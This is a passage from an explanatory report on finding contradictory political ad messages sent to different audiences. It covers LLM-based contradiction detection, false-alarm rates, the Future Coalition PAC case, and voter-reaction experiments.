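| Factual inconsistency | Knowledge of the world shows that one makes the other doubtful | Extensive social benefits, and lower taxes for everybody | 122 |
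| Indirect inconsistency | Both can be true, but they oppose each other on some value | Stricter data privacy, and very precise targeted advertising | 179 |
| Consistent | The statements agree | | 96 |
| Unrelated | Neither bears on the other | | 118 |

Of the three types, only surface contradictions are contradictions in the strict sense. Promises about benefits and taxes, for example, can be compatible because a government could pay for extensive benefits by borrowing instead of raising taxes. Future Coalition's overall claims, that Harris would always support Israel and that she was campaigning for Palestine, probably belong under factual inconsistency, because a reader has to know something about the conflict to see the clash. Exxon's ads on carbon capture and on the virtues of oil are indirectly inconsistent at most. Grouping messages by topic could miss some inconsistencies, since promises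 about benefits and taxes could easily end up in different groups and never be compared.

Eleven annotators labeled the pairs, at least five per pair, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.528 for the five labels. It was 0.507 when the researchers merged the three types of inconsistency into one and used a version of the measure for unordered labels. The researchers treated the majority label as correct and broke ties at random for about 16% of the pairs. The same annotators were accidentally shown 190 pairs more than once and sometimes changed their answer, most often from factual to indirect inconsistency.

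The researchers then compared how well four language models and individual annotators predicted the majority label. The table gives the scores of the two best models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing. The last column is the researchers' estimate of the highest realistic score, given how much people disagree.

| | One person | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.3 70B | Estimated ceiling |
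|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent, any type | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.786 |
| Surface contradiction | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.675 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.256 | 0.183 | 0.215 | 0.573 |
| Indirect inconsistency | 0.248 | 0.174 | 0.278 | 0.591 |

The models were about as good as one person at recognising that two statements were inconsistent. Both models and people were much worse at identifying the type of inconsistency. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used the indirect label far too often. These errors matter because the type largely determines how serious an accusation is. One reviewer's opinion, whether a person's or a model's, is weak evidence that a campaign has contradicted itself. A newspaper would do better to ask five people and publish only the cases that most of them call surface contradictions.

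The test is also much easier than searching a campaign's messages. The statements were already paired, each was only about a sentence long, and 484 of the 698 pairs (69%) were inconsistent. In a real collection, almost no pairs would be. Sagimbayeva and colleagues suggest filtering by topic to avoid comparing every pair, but they left that for future work.

### What newer models can do

The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published scores on it for current models. Models improved quickly on formal puzzles. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which models received contradictory statements about the relations between places on a fictional map and were free to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 cases, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in 98.95%. But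 the statements were precise and the models needed no outside knowledge to compare them, which is seldom true of political claims.

Privacy policies are closer to real campaign material, since companies write them for the public and often vaguely. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could find contradictions within the policies of ten popular apps. Each model ran twice, once with a simple request and once with a precise definition of a contradiction. The four runs together flagged about 120 possible contradictions, of which the researchers judged 18 to be real. An older specialised tool flagged five, all false.

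TikTok's policy contained one of the real contradictions. The company says it doesn't share personal information for advertising based on people's behaviour across different services, but elsewhere says it shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. A typical false alarm came from WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions.

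Giving GPT-5.2 a definition of contradiction raised the share of its flags that were real from 9.1% to 26.3%. An investigator should therefore tell the model exactly what counts as a contradiction, for instance that a difference of emphasis does not.

Each attempt also missed most of what the others found. Only 3 of the 18 real contradictions turned up in more than one attempt. GPT-5.2's most precise attempt, in which it had the definition, produced 19 flags, of which five must have been real, so it caught at most 28% of the known contradictions. When Sami and colleagues searched the federal manual, they reduced false alarms by keeping only contradictions that several models agreed on, but the same rule would have discarded 15 of the 18 real contradictions in the privacy policies.

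Sami and colleagues got better results by checking suspicious pairs one at a time than by giving a model a whole collection and asking for the contradictions, which scored 0.340 at best. GPT-5 mini first screened the pairs and kept any that looked like plausible contradictions. It caught 92 to 100% of the contradictions, but only 9 to 36% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. A model then reread each flagged pair with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair. This surrounding text cut the false alarms in one comparison from 29 to 5, often because the next clause contained an exception. Giving the model search tools and several rounds to investigate worked less well than showing it the surrounding text.

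A model's political bias might also affect its judgement. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked language models to react to politicians' posts on X. Most of the models tended to support posts by Democrats and oppose posts by Republicans. This may not make them read a Republican's two promises less charitably than a Democrat's, but an investigator should check by swapping the party names in a sample of pairs and seeing whether the labels change. Sagimbayeva and colleagues removed party and politicians' names from their statements to reduce this kind of bias.

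### The false-alarm problem

As in the search for linked accounts, real cases are so rare among all possible pairs that most flagged pairs can be false positives. In an invented example, an investigator extracts 1,200 claims from one network of sponsors, which makes 719,400 pairs. If the claims fall into 20 equal topics, 35,400 pairs share a topic, and if half of those pairs reached different audiences, 17,700 remain. Suppose ten of these are true contradictions and the classifier catches nine.

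| | 2% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True contradictions flagged | 9 | 9 |
| False flags | About 354 | About 18 |
| Share of flags that are real | 2.5% | 33% |
| Review time at five minutes a flag | 30 hours | Just over 2 hours |

There are 1,769 harmless pairs for every true contradiction, so with a classifier that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless pairs, the investigator would spend 30 hours finding nine cases. If she skipped the filters for topic and audience, even the better classifier would produce about 719 false flags.

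The hypothetical rate of contradictions isn't unreasonably low. The federal manual had 2,449 clauses, or about three million pairs of clauses, and Sami and colleagues confirmed two contradictions. They may well have missed some, but even 50 contradictions would be one in 60,000 pairs.

The 0.1% rate is also realistic. The ten privacy policies contained 1,956 sentences, or at least 190,000 pairs within a policy. If one pair in 20 shared a topic, as in the example, GPT-5.2's 14 false flags would be a rate of about 0.15%. But catching 90% of contradictions at the same time is unrealistic. GPT-5.2 caught 28% or less, and at that rate the investigator would find fewer than three of the ten. Sami and colleagues did much better on both counts. Their score of 0.840 is possible only if the system caught at least 72% of the contradictions and at least 72% of its flags were real. But they were searching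 formal rules, and they had planted many of the contradictions themselves.

Ranking helps only if true contradictions tend to rank near the top. Semnani and colleagues' system scored each Wikipedia fact on how likely it was to contradict another. Among facts that software had already picked out as suspicious, it ranked a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one 75.1% of the time. If it did equally well on the 354 false flags, about 88 of them would rank above a typical true contradiction. The system used GPT-4o, so one with a current model should do better.

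An investigator can also rank pairs of claims by whether their dates overlap and how much their audiences differ. One simple score multiplies the model's estimated probability that two claims conflict by the distance between their audiences. A pair with a 90% chance of conflict and an audience distance of 0.75 would score about 0.68, while a pair with a 95% chance and a distance of 0.1 would score about 0.10. Nobody has tested whether a score like this puts the serious cases first.

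Software helps people find contradictions faster, but people still have to make the final judgement. When Semnani and colleagues applied their system to 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. The researchers also asked eight experienced editors to look for contradictions for half an hour with the system and half an hour with any other tools they liked. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the system. The trial was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions.

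### Quotation, irony and video

Ads often repeat things their sponsors don't believe. An ad may quote an opponent to attack her, or let a supporter speak for himself. If the extracted claim leaves out whose plan it describes, "My opponent would close the hospital" becomes a promise to close the hospital, which contradicts the candidate's real promise to keep it open. Semnani and colleagues found that their system made similar mistakes. For example, it might flag one person's belief that the Earth is flat as contradicting another's belief that it is round. An investigator should record the sponsor, speaker and subject of each claim separately.

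Reposts on social media are harder to compare, because a politician may share a post to endorse it or to make fun of it. Osman and colleagues started with 108,125 posts by politicians and dropped about 56,000 that were reposts, mentioned other accounts or contained links, partly because a model couldn't interpret them without the missing context. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone searching for contradictions would lose about half of the posts by doing the same.

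Irony reverses the literal meaning of a sentence, and a single post often gives no sign of it. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, give the example "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" They asked seven models to say whether people posting on an old American political forum were on the left or the right. From one post alone, the models were right 34 to 42.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they may often have declined to choose. With a summary of the person's earlier posts, they were right 53.5 to 74% of the time.

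The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the summary included a guess at the author's politics. The models may have repeated the guess without interpreting the post any better. That habit would be harmful in a search for contradictions. For example, a model with information that Future Coalition opposed Harris could classify both the Michigan ads, which praised her support for Israel, and the Pennsylvania ads as attacks on her, and report that the PAC had been perfectly consistent. The PAC's aim was consistent, since both sets of ads were meant to cost her votes, but the messages viewers heard contradicted each other. The investigator should have the software compare the literal claims first, and use the sender's history only afterwards, to rule out sarcasm that the audience would have understood.

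With video, the investigator first has to extract the words. Software can transcribe the narration and read on-screen text, and the claims can then go through the same steps as any others. Capozzi and Brady and Islam skipped the extraction and used only the ads' written text.

Campaigns also make claims with pictures. The Pennsylvania ads showed Harris's face over a Palestinian flag, a message that a transcript would miss. Models that accept images can describe such a scene, but deciding what it asserts takes judgement, and two reviewers may disagree. Edits can also be hard to detect. The Harris campaign's clip for Jewish voters used only her own words but left out her remarks about Palestinian suffering. An investigator would have to compare the clip with the whole speech to notice the cut.

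### Coded language

Some phrases mean more to one group of listeners than to others, so a sender can make a promise that only part of the audience recognises. In a 2004 presidential debate, George W. Bush said he wouldn't choose a Supreme Court judge who agreed with the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 ruling in favour of slavery. Most viewers probably found the remark odd, but opponents of abortion often compare Dred Scott with Roe v. Wade, the ruling that then protected abortion rights, and some people took it as a promise to appoint judges who would overturn Roe. People disagree about whether Bush intended this.

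Comparing messages can't reveal a case like this, just as it can't reveal deliberate vagueness, because everybody received the same words. It would also fail if the sender used the phrase only with the people who understand it, because a classifier would find nothing in the literal text that conflicted with what other people heard.

The wording of a message also doesn't reliably show whom it is for. *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (2026) reports that the intended audience of a political message was generally harder to identify than its purpose. The gap was largest, at only 2.23 percentage points, for messages aimed at a politician's own constituents. For messages to a national audience, the partisan slant was slightly harder to identify than the audience, because slant often depends on subtle cues.

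Sagimbayeva and colleagues considered adding a type of inconsistency that depends only on stereotypes, such as a Democrat who dislikes lattes. They left it out because it was too subjective and they had no reliable source of political stereotypes. Coded language relies on the same kind of association, so their scale would label many coded promises as unrelated to the public statements they undercut.

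A more promising approach is to compare listeners' interpretations instead of messages. An investigator could show the same phrase to a few hundred people from each of two segments and ask what the candidate had promised. If 70% of one group and 5% of the other named the same promise, the phrase would be conveying a promise that most of the second group missed. Mutual information would work here too, with listeners' interpretations in place of the sponsor's messages. The survey wouldn't prove that the sender intended that promise. It would also have to start from a phrase that somebody already suspected, and people who understand a coded phrase have little reason to report it.

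## Does exposing a contradiction change anything?

Reporters exposed Future Coalition's contradictory ads nearly seven weeks before the 2024 election, and the PAC went on running them. Nobody seems to have measured whether the coverage changed any votes, but researchers have run survey experiments on how voters react to messages meant for other people, to broken promises and to vagueness. Voters penalise candidates for some of these, but the penalty depends heavily on the sender and on whether the voter likes the position.

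### After the Future Coalition story

The PAC had spent nearly $530,000 by the time Jewish Insider connected the two sets of ads. Some of the criticism came from the PAC's own side. Jason Roe, the Republican strategist who had seen the Michigan ads, called the approach manipulative. Eric Levine, a fundraiser on the board of the Republican Jewish Coalition, worried instead that praise for Harris would give some Jews "license to vote for her". Adrian Hemond, another Michigan strategist, found the false flag "distasteful" but said all political consultants do this kind of thing. Larry Ceisler, a Democratic operative in Pennsylvania, expected little effect because the targeted voters already had a good idea of how they would vote.

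In October, Jewish Insider found a new batch of contradictory ads, including one in Michigan that called Harris and her husband "America's pro-Israel power couple". The PAC's spending had reached nearly $1.6 million, about three times the September figure. The PAC did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Meanwhile, 404 Media reported that a related PAC was telling likely Black voters on Snapchat that Harris wanted to ban menthol cigarettes.

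Future Coalition also changed its name to FC PAC that month, according to Al Jazeera. The reason may have been innocent, but a voter who looked up the new name would have been less likely to find September's coverage. Maya Berry of the Arab American Institute, a think tank, told Al Jazeera that the ads were disinformation and "both anti-Semitic and anti-Arab".

Faster detection would have helped little, since reporters found the story almost immediately. Trump's wins in both states don't show that the ads worked or that the coverage failed, because many Arab American voters in Michigan were angry about Gaza before the PAC existed.

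### When a message reaches the wrong voters

*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) reports an October 2010 experiment in which 2,500 Americans read about an invented congressional candidate named Williams. The researchers randomly assigned his party (Democrat or Republican) and the group he had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" (the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives). People then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100. About a third answered "not sure", and the researchers left them out.

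Williams scored about 50 when he promised to work for the middle class and mostly about 30 when he named a narrower group. Union members and Latinos themselves showed no clear preference for the promise aimed at them, though the sample included few of either. Born-again Christians, however, rated a Republican over 20 points higher when he promised to work for religious conservatives.

*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) reports several experiments on targeted messages and concludes that the losses among people who saw a message meant for another group were enough to cancel the gains from targeting. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, non-Latinos who saw a promise to Latinos rated the candidate, Williams, about 25 points lower than those who saw a promise to the middle class.

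Campaigns do send messages to the wrong people. Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people targeted as Latino don't identify as Latino, and a voter database listed him as an unmarried Protestant when he is married and Jewish. If 100 people receive a Latino appeal and 25 of them rate the candidate 25 points lower because of it, the other 75 would have to rate the candidate more than 8 points higher on average to make up the loss.

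A real contradiction might hurt a candidate more than these promises did, since a promise to work for Latinos doesn't contradict a promise to work for the middle class. But participants knew almost nothing else about Williams, so any single fact had a large effect on their opinion of him. Those who disliked the narrow promises may also have been objecting to the policies they expected from him rather than to pandering.

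Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, used more realistic material. Kang based emails and television ads for an invented Senate candidate on a real campaign's, then showed different sets of them to 1,137 Americans. Participants' views of the candidate depended on which messages they received, and messages meant for other voters could either help or hurt the candidate.

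### When a politician changes position

Research on flip-flopping comes closest to testing how voters react to contradiction. In *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop*, Gooch (2022) surveyed nearly 2,700 Americans about a fictional politician who campaigned on letting more asylum seekers into the United States. Each participant read one scenario.

| Scenario | Average favourability |
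|---|---|
| Supports a higher cap while campaigning | 49.0 |
| Still supports it in office | 53.3 |
| Opposes it in office | 42.8 |
| Opposes it, and voters call this a flip-flop | 46.4 |
| Opposes it, and the media call this a flip-flop | 46.6 |
| Opposes it, and activists call this a flip-flop | 44.9 |

Breaking the promise cost the politician 10.5 points compared with keeping it. Criticism from voters or the media then won back more than a third of the loss, perhaps because it looked like piling on. (The smaller recovery after activists' criticism could be due to chance.)

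Everyone who read the criticism already knew about the broken promise, whereas a report on hidden messages reveals the contradiction. The result therefore doesn't show that press exposure helps a politician who contradicts herself. It does suggest that reporters should print the two messages together and limit the condemnation. The result comes from one policy and a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit and may not represent the public.

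Voters also care whether a politician moved toward their own position or away from it. Sarah Croco, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, ran survey experiments in 2016 and 2019 and found that respondents did not penalize a politician who switched to their own position, according to MPR News' *The political ‘flip-flop’ attack doesn’t always pack a punch for voters* (2024). People who agreed with the new position thought the politician had come to the right view, while those who disagreed called the politician unprincipled.

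These findings are hard to apply to contradictory promises, because a politician who has changed her mind still has a current position. Suppose a hotel owner learns that the candidate who promised him a runway has promised his neighbours that she will stop it. He may decide that she lied to the neighbours and is really on his side, so he has no reason to stop supporting her. Or he may decide that he can't trust either promise. None of these experiments presented people with two incompatible promises from the same week, so they don't show which reaction is more common.

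Two studies hint that voters would be fairly harsh on a candidate whose contradictions were exposed. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians* reports two experiments in which the damage from changing position varied by issue and shrank as time passed. A candidate who says opposite things in the same week can't benefit from the passage of time. In *The Way She Moves*, an experiment with 6,957 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, participants took a negative view of politicians who often changed position.

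### Tailoring, targeting and notices

In *How Much Tailoring Is too Much*, Gahn (2024) had 3,217 Germans rate campaign messages that matched them to varying degrees. They liked moderately tailored messages and disliked highly tailored ones, even when the message didn't mention personal data. The backlash was strongest among men who received messages tailored to men. Voters apparently notice when a message fits them too closely, which gives campaigns some reason for restraint. But a campaign can contradict itself without tailoring its messages closely. "She'll stop the runway" would look like an ordinary promise to anyone who received it, even if other voters were promised the opposite.

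Who sent the ad also affects whether people accept it. *Citizens' acceptance of data-driven political campaigning* (Vliegenthart, Vrielink and colleagues, 2024) reports a February 2023 survey of 14,390 people in 25 countries. Each person read three randomly varied descriptions of a targeted ad. The sender was either a party the person had voted for or one they would never vote for. The party had used either the person's social media activity or a wider mix of data that included their emailing behaviour and employment history.

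On a scale from 1 to 7, the average acceptability was 3.24, so people were mildly against these ads. An ad from a party they liked scored 0.20 points higher than one from a party they disliked, and using the more detailed data lowered the score by 0.07. Both effects are small. The descriptions didn't mention what the party was telling other people.

Notices on ads don't include that information either, and readers may not absorb what the notices do contain. Matthew Binford tracked the eye movements of 120 people to test the "paid for by" line that Facebook added to political ads in 2018. People looked at the line but were no better at identifying who had paid. But in a larger online experiment with 1,331 participants, *Shielding citizens*, notices modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act and the American Honest Ads Act made people more aware that an ad was trying to persuade them. There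 was little sign that the notices made ads less effective, which is reassuring for honest advertisers but also means that a notice alone is unlikely to undo a deceptive ad.

### Why the penalty can fail

These experiments all tested voters' reactions to a candidate or a party. An outside group isn't on the ballot, so voters can't punish it directly. The candidate it helps could suffer instead, but only if voters hold him responsible for what the group says.

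Exposure can also discredit the sender without changing what people think about the subject. Suppose a Dearborn voter who was angry about Gaza learned that Republicans had paid for the ads praising Harris's support for Israel. She would have good reason to resent the trick, but much of what the ads said was true, and it would still count against Harris.

Partisans tend to forgive their own side. Croco, McDonald and Turitto argue in *Freedom to Flip-Flop* (2019) that opinions of Donald Trump were so fixed that they didn't move even when he reversed himself on a major policy, as he did that year on withdrawing troops from Syria. Partisan loyalty protects popular candidates more than groups like Future Coalition, because the potential Harris supporters that PAC was trying to reach had no attachment to it.

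The correction may also miss the people who saw the ads. In the invented runway district, a candidate gets 1,000 votes by making both promises and 500 by taking a side. If a newspaper's report reaches 10% of her voters and all of those readers abandon her, she still has 900 votes. The report would have to reach more than half of her voters before she would have done better by taking a side, and few local papers reach that large a share. Her opponent could spread the story further, but her supporters may discount it because it comes from him.

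### Responding to a contradiction

The usual response to a contradictory campaign is press coverage, which can make a message matter to people it wasn't meant for. A study by Pinar Yildirim and Camilo García-Jimeno, described in Knowledge at Wharton, found that speeches that excite a candidate's loyal supporters can put off undecided voters when the media cover them widely. A campaign that relies on keeping its audiences separate has the same weakness. But the people who read political news are often not the people who saw the ad, particularly in local races.

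Showing each audience the other version would be more direct. This would have suited the Future Coalition case especially well, because each ad rebutted the other. A Michigan viewer who had heard that Harris would always support Israel would have learned that the same group was accusing her of "pandering to Palestine". A Jewish voter near Pittsburgh would have seen the praise that Levine feared would win Harris votes. Both would have had a fuller picture of a mixed record, without a fact-checker having to decide which ad was right.

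Showing 100,000 people a reply three times would cost only about $5,000. That assumes the price Future Coalition paid for its Facebook and Instagram ads, which was about $16 per thousand views based on Syracuse University's estimates. Google and Snapchat had published the ZIP codes that Future Coalition targeted, so a newspaper, a civic group or the Harris campaign could have aimed a reply at the same places.

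If a sponsor targets an ad using an uploaded list of names, outsiders can't reach the same audience, so only the platform could deliver the reply. Binford's result suggests that the reply should show the other ad itself rather than rely on small print, but nobody seems to have tested how much this would help.

Platforms could also penalise the sponsor by removing its ads or suspending its account. Meta's rules on inauthentic behaviour didn't stop Progress 2028, so they are unlikely to stop a group that contradicts itself under its own name. A new rule against contradiction would require the platform to judge what political statements mean, sometimes days before a vote. A suspended group could return under another name, and removing the ads could also remove the evidence. Penalties make more sense for violations a platform can check, such as a false sponsor name or an undeclared political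 ad, which some laws also punish.

A platform or university could instead give journalists a tool that compares a sponsor's messages across audiences. Reporters didn't need such a tool in Future Coalition's case, but it would be much more useful in a contest over a runway or a hospital, where there may be only one local reporter and nobody has thought to compare the messages. The reporter would still have to do what the software can't, such as ask the sponsor for an explanation.

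### How the tools could do harm

The most obvious danger is partisan use. A party could run the tool only on its opponents and publish the results, leaving the impression that only the opponents contradict themselves. The anonymous texts that accused Harris of running "conflicting ads" in 2024 show that campaigns will make this accusation even without a tool.

Parties already pay researchers to search their opponents' records. A contradiction found by a rival is still real, and anyone can check it by reading the two messages. The bias comes from choosing whom to search, so a non-partisan group should check every sponsor above a certain level of spending in a race and publish the full list, including the sponsors with no contradictions. Readers could then easily put a party's selective findings in context.

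A detection tool could also lead people to accuse honest campaigns of lying. It will raise many false alarms, and a campaign wrongly accused on the last weekend before the vote has no time to recover. Campaigns commonly tailor their messages without contradicting themselves, for example by talking to pensioners about pensions and to students about rent. This tells each group something it wants to know, and Gahn's results suggest that voters like it in moderation.

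Accusations of contradiction should meet a high bar before publication. The two claims should concern the same person or policy and overlap in time, and several people should agree that one speaker couldn't sincerely make both. The sponsor should get a chance to reply, and readers should see both messages in full. This standard would exclude cases like Harris's two ads on Israel and Gaza, which differed only in emphasis. It would also miss some real deception, but that is acceptable because a few false accusations could discredit the accurate ones. Campaigns should not be ranked by an "inconsistency" score, which would count tailoring and lying together.

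The worry that detection would push campaigns towards vagueness is harder to answer. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, used an August 2007 survey of 1,001 American adults to test whether vagueness loses votes. Participants chose between two candidates based on their positions on the level of government services. One took an exact position on a seven-point scale, such as a medium increase. The other gave only a range, such as a decrease of unspecified size.

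Across all the match-ups, people chose the vague candidate half the time. When a voter stood midway between the precise candidate and the middle of the vague candidate's range, over 60% preferred the vague one. When the precise candidate stood in the middle of that range, the vague one got 32% of the choices without party labels and 50% with them. People also tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party was closer to their views than the range implied. A campaign that replaced contradictory promises with vague ones might therefore lose little, and some voters would still be wrong about where it stood.

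But vagueness works better on some issues than others. *Too Important to Ignore* (2022) reports an experiment in which people were less likely to read their own views into a vague politician, and more likely to penalise the vagueness, when they cared more about the issue. These are also the issues on which contradictory promises help a campaign most. A hotel owner whose vote depends only on the runway is unlikely to settle for a promise to "look at all the options".

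A vague statement is also easier to challenge than a hidden promise. Everybody hears the same words, so an opponent or reporter can ask the candidate in public what she means. If she refuses to answer, voters at least know she hasn't committed herself, whereas each group that received one of her two runway promises believed she had.
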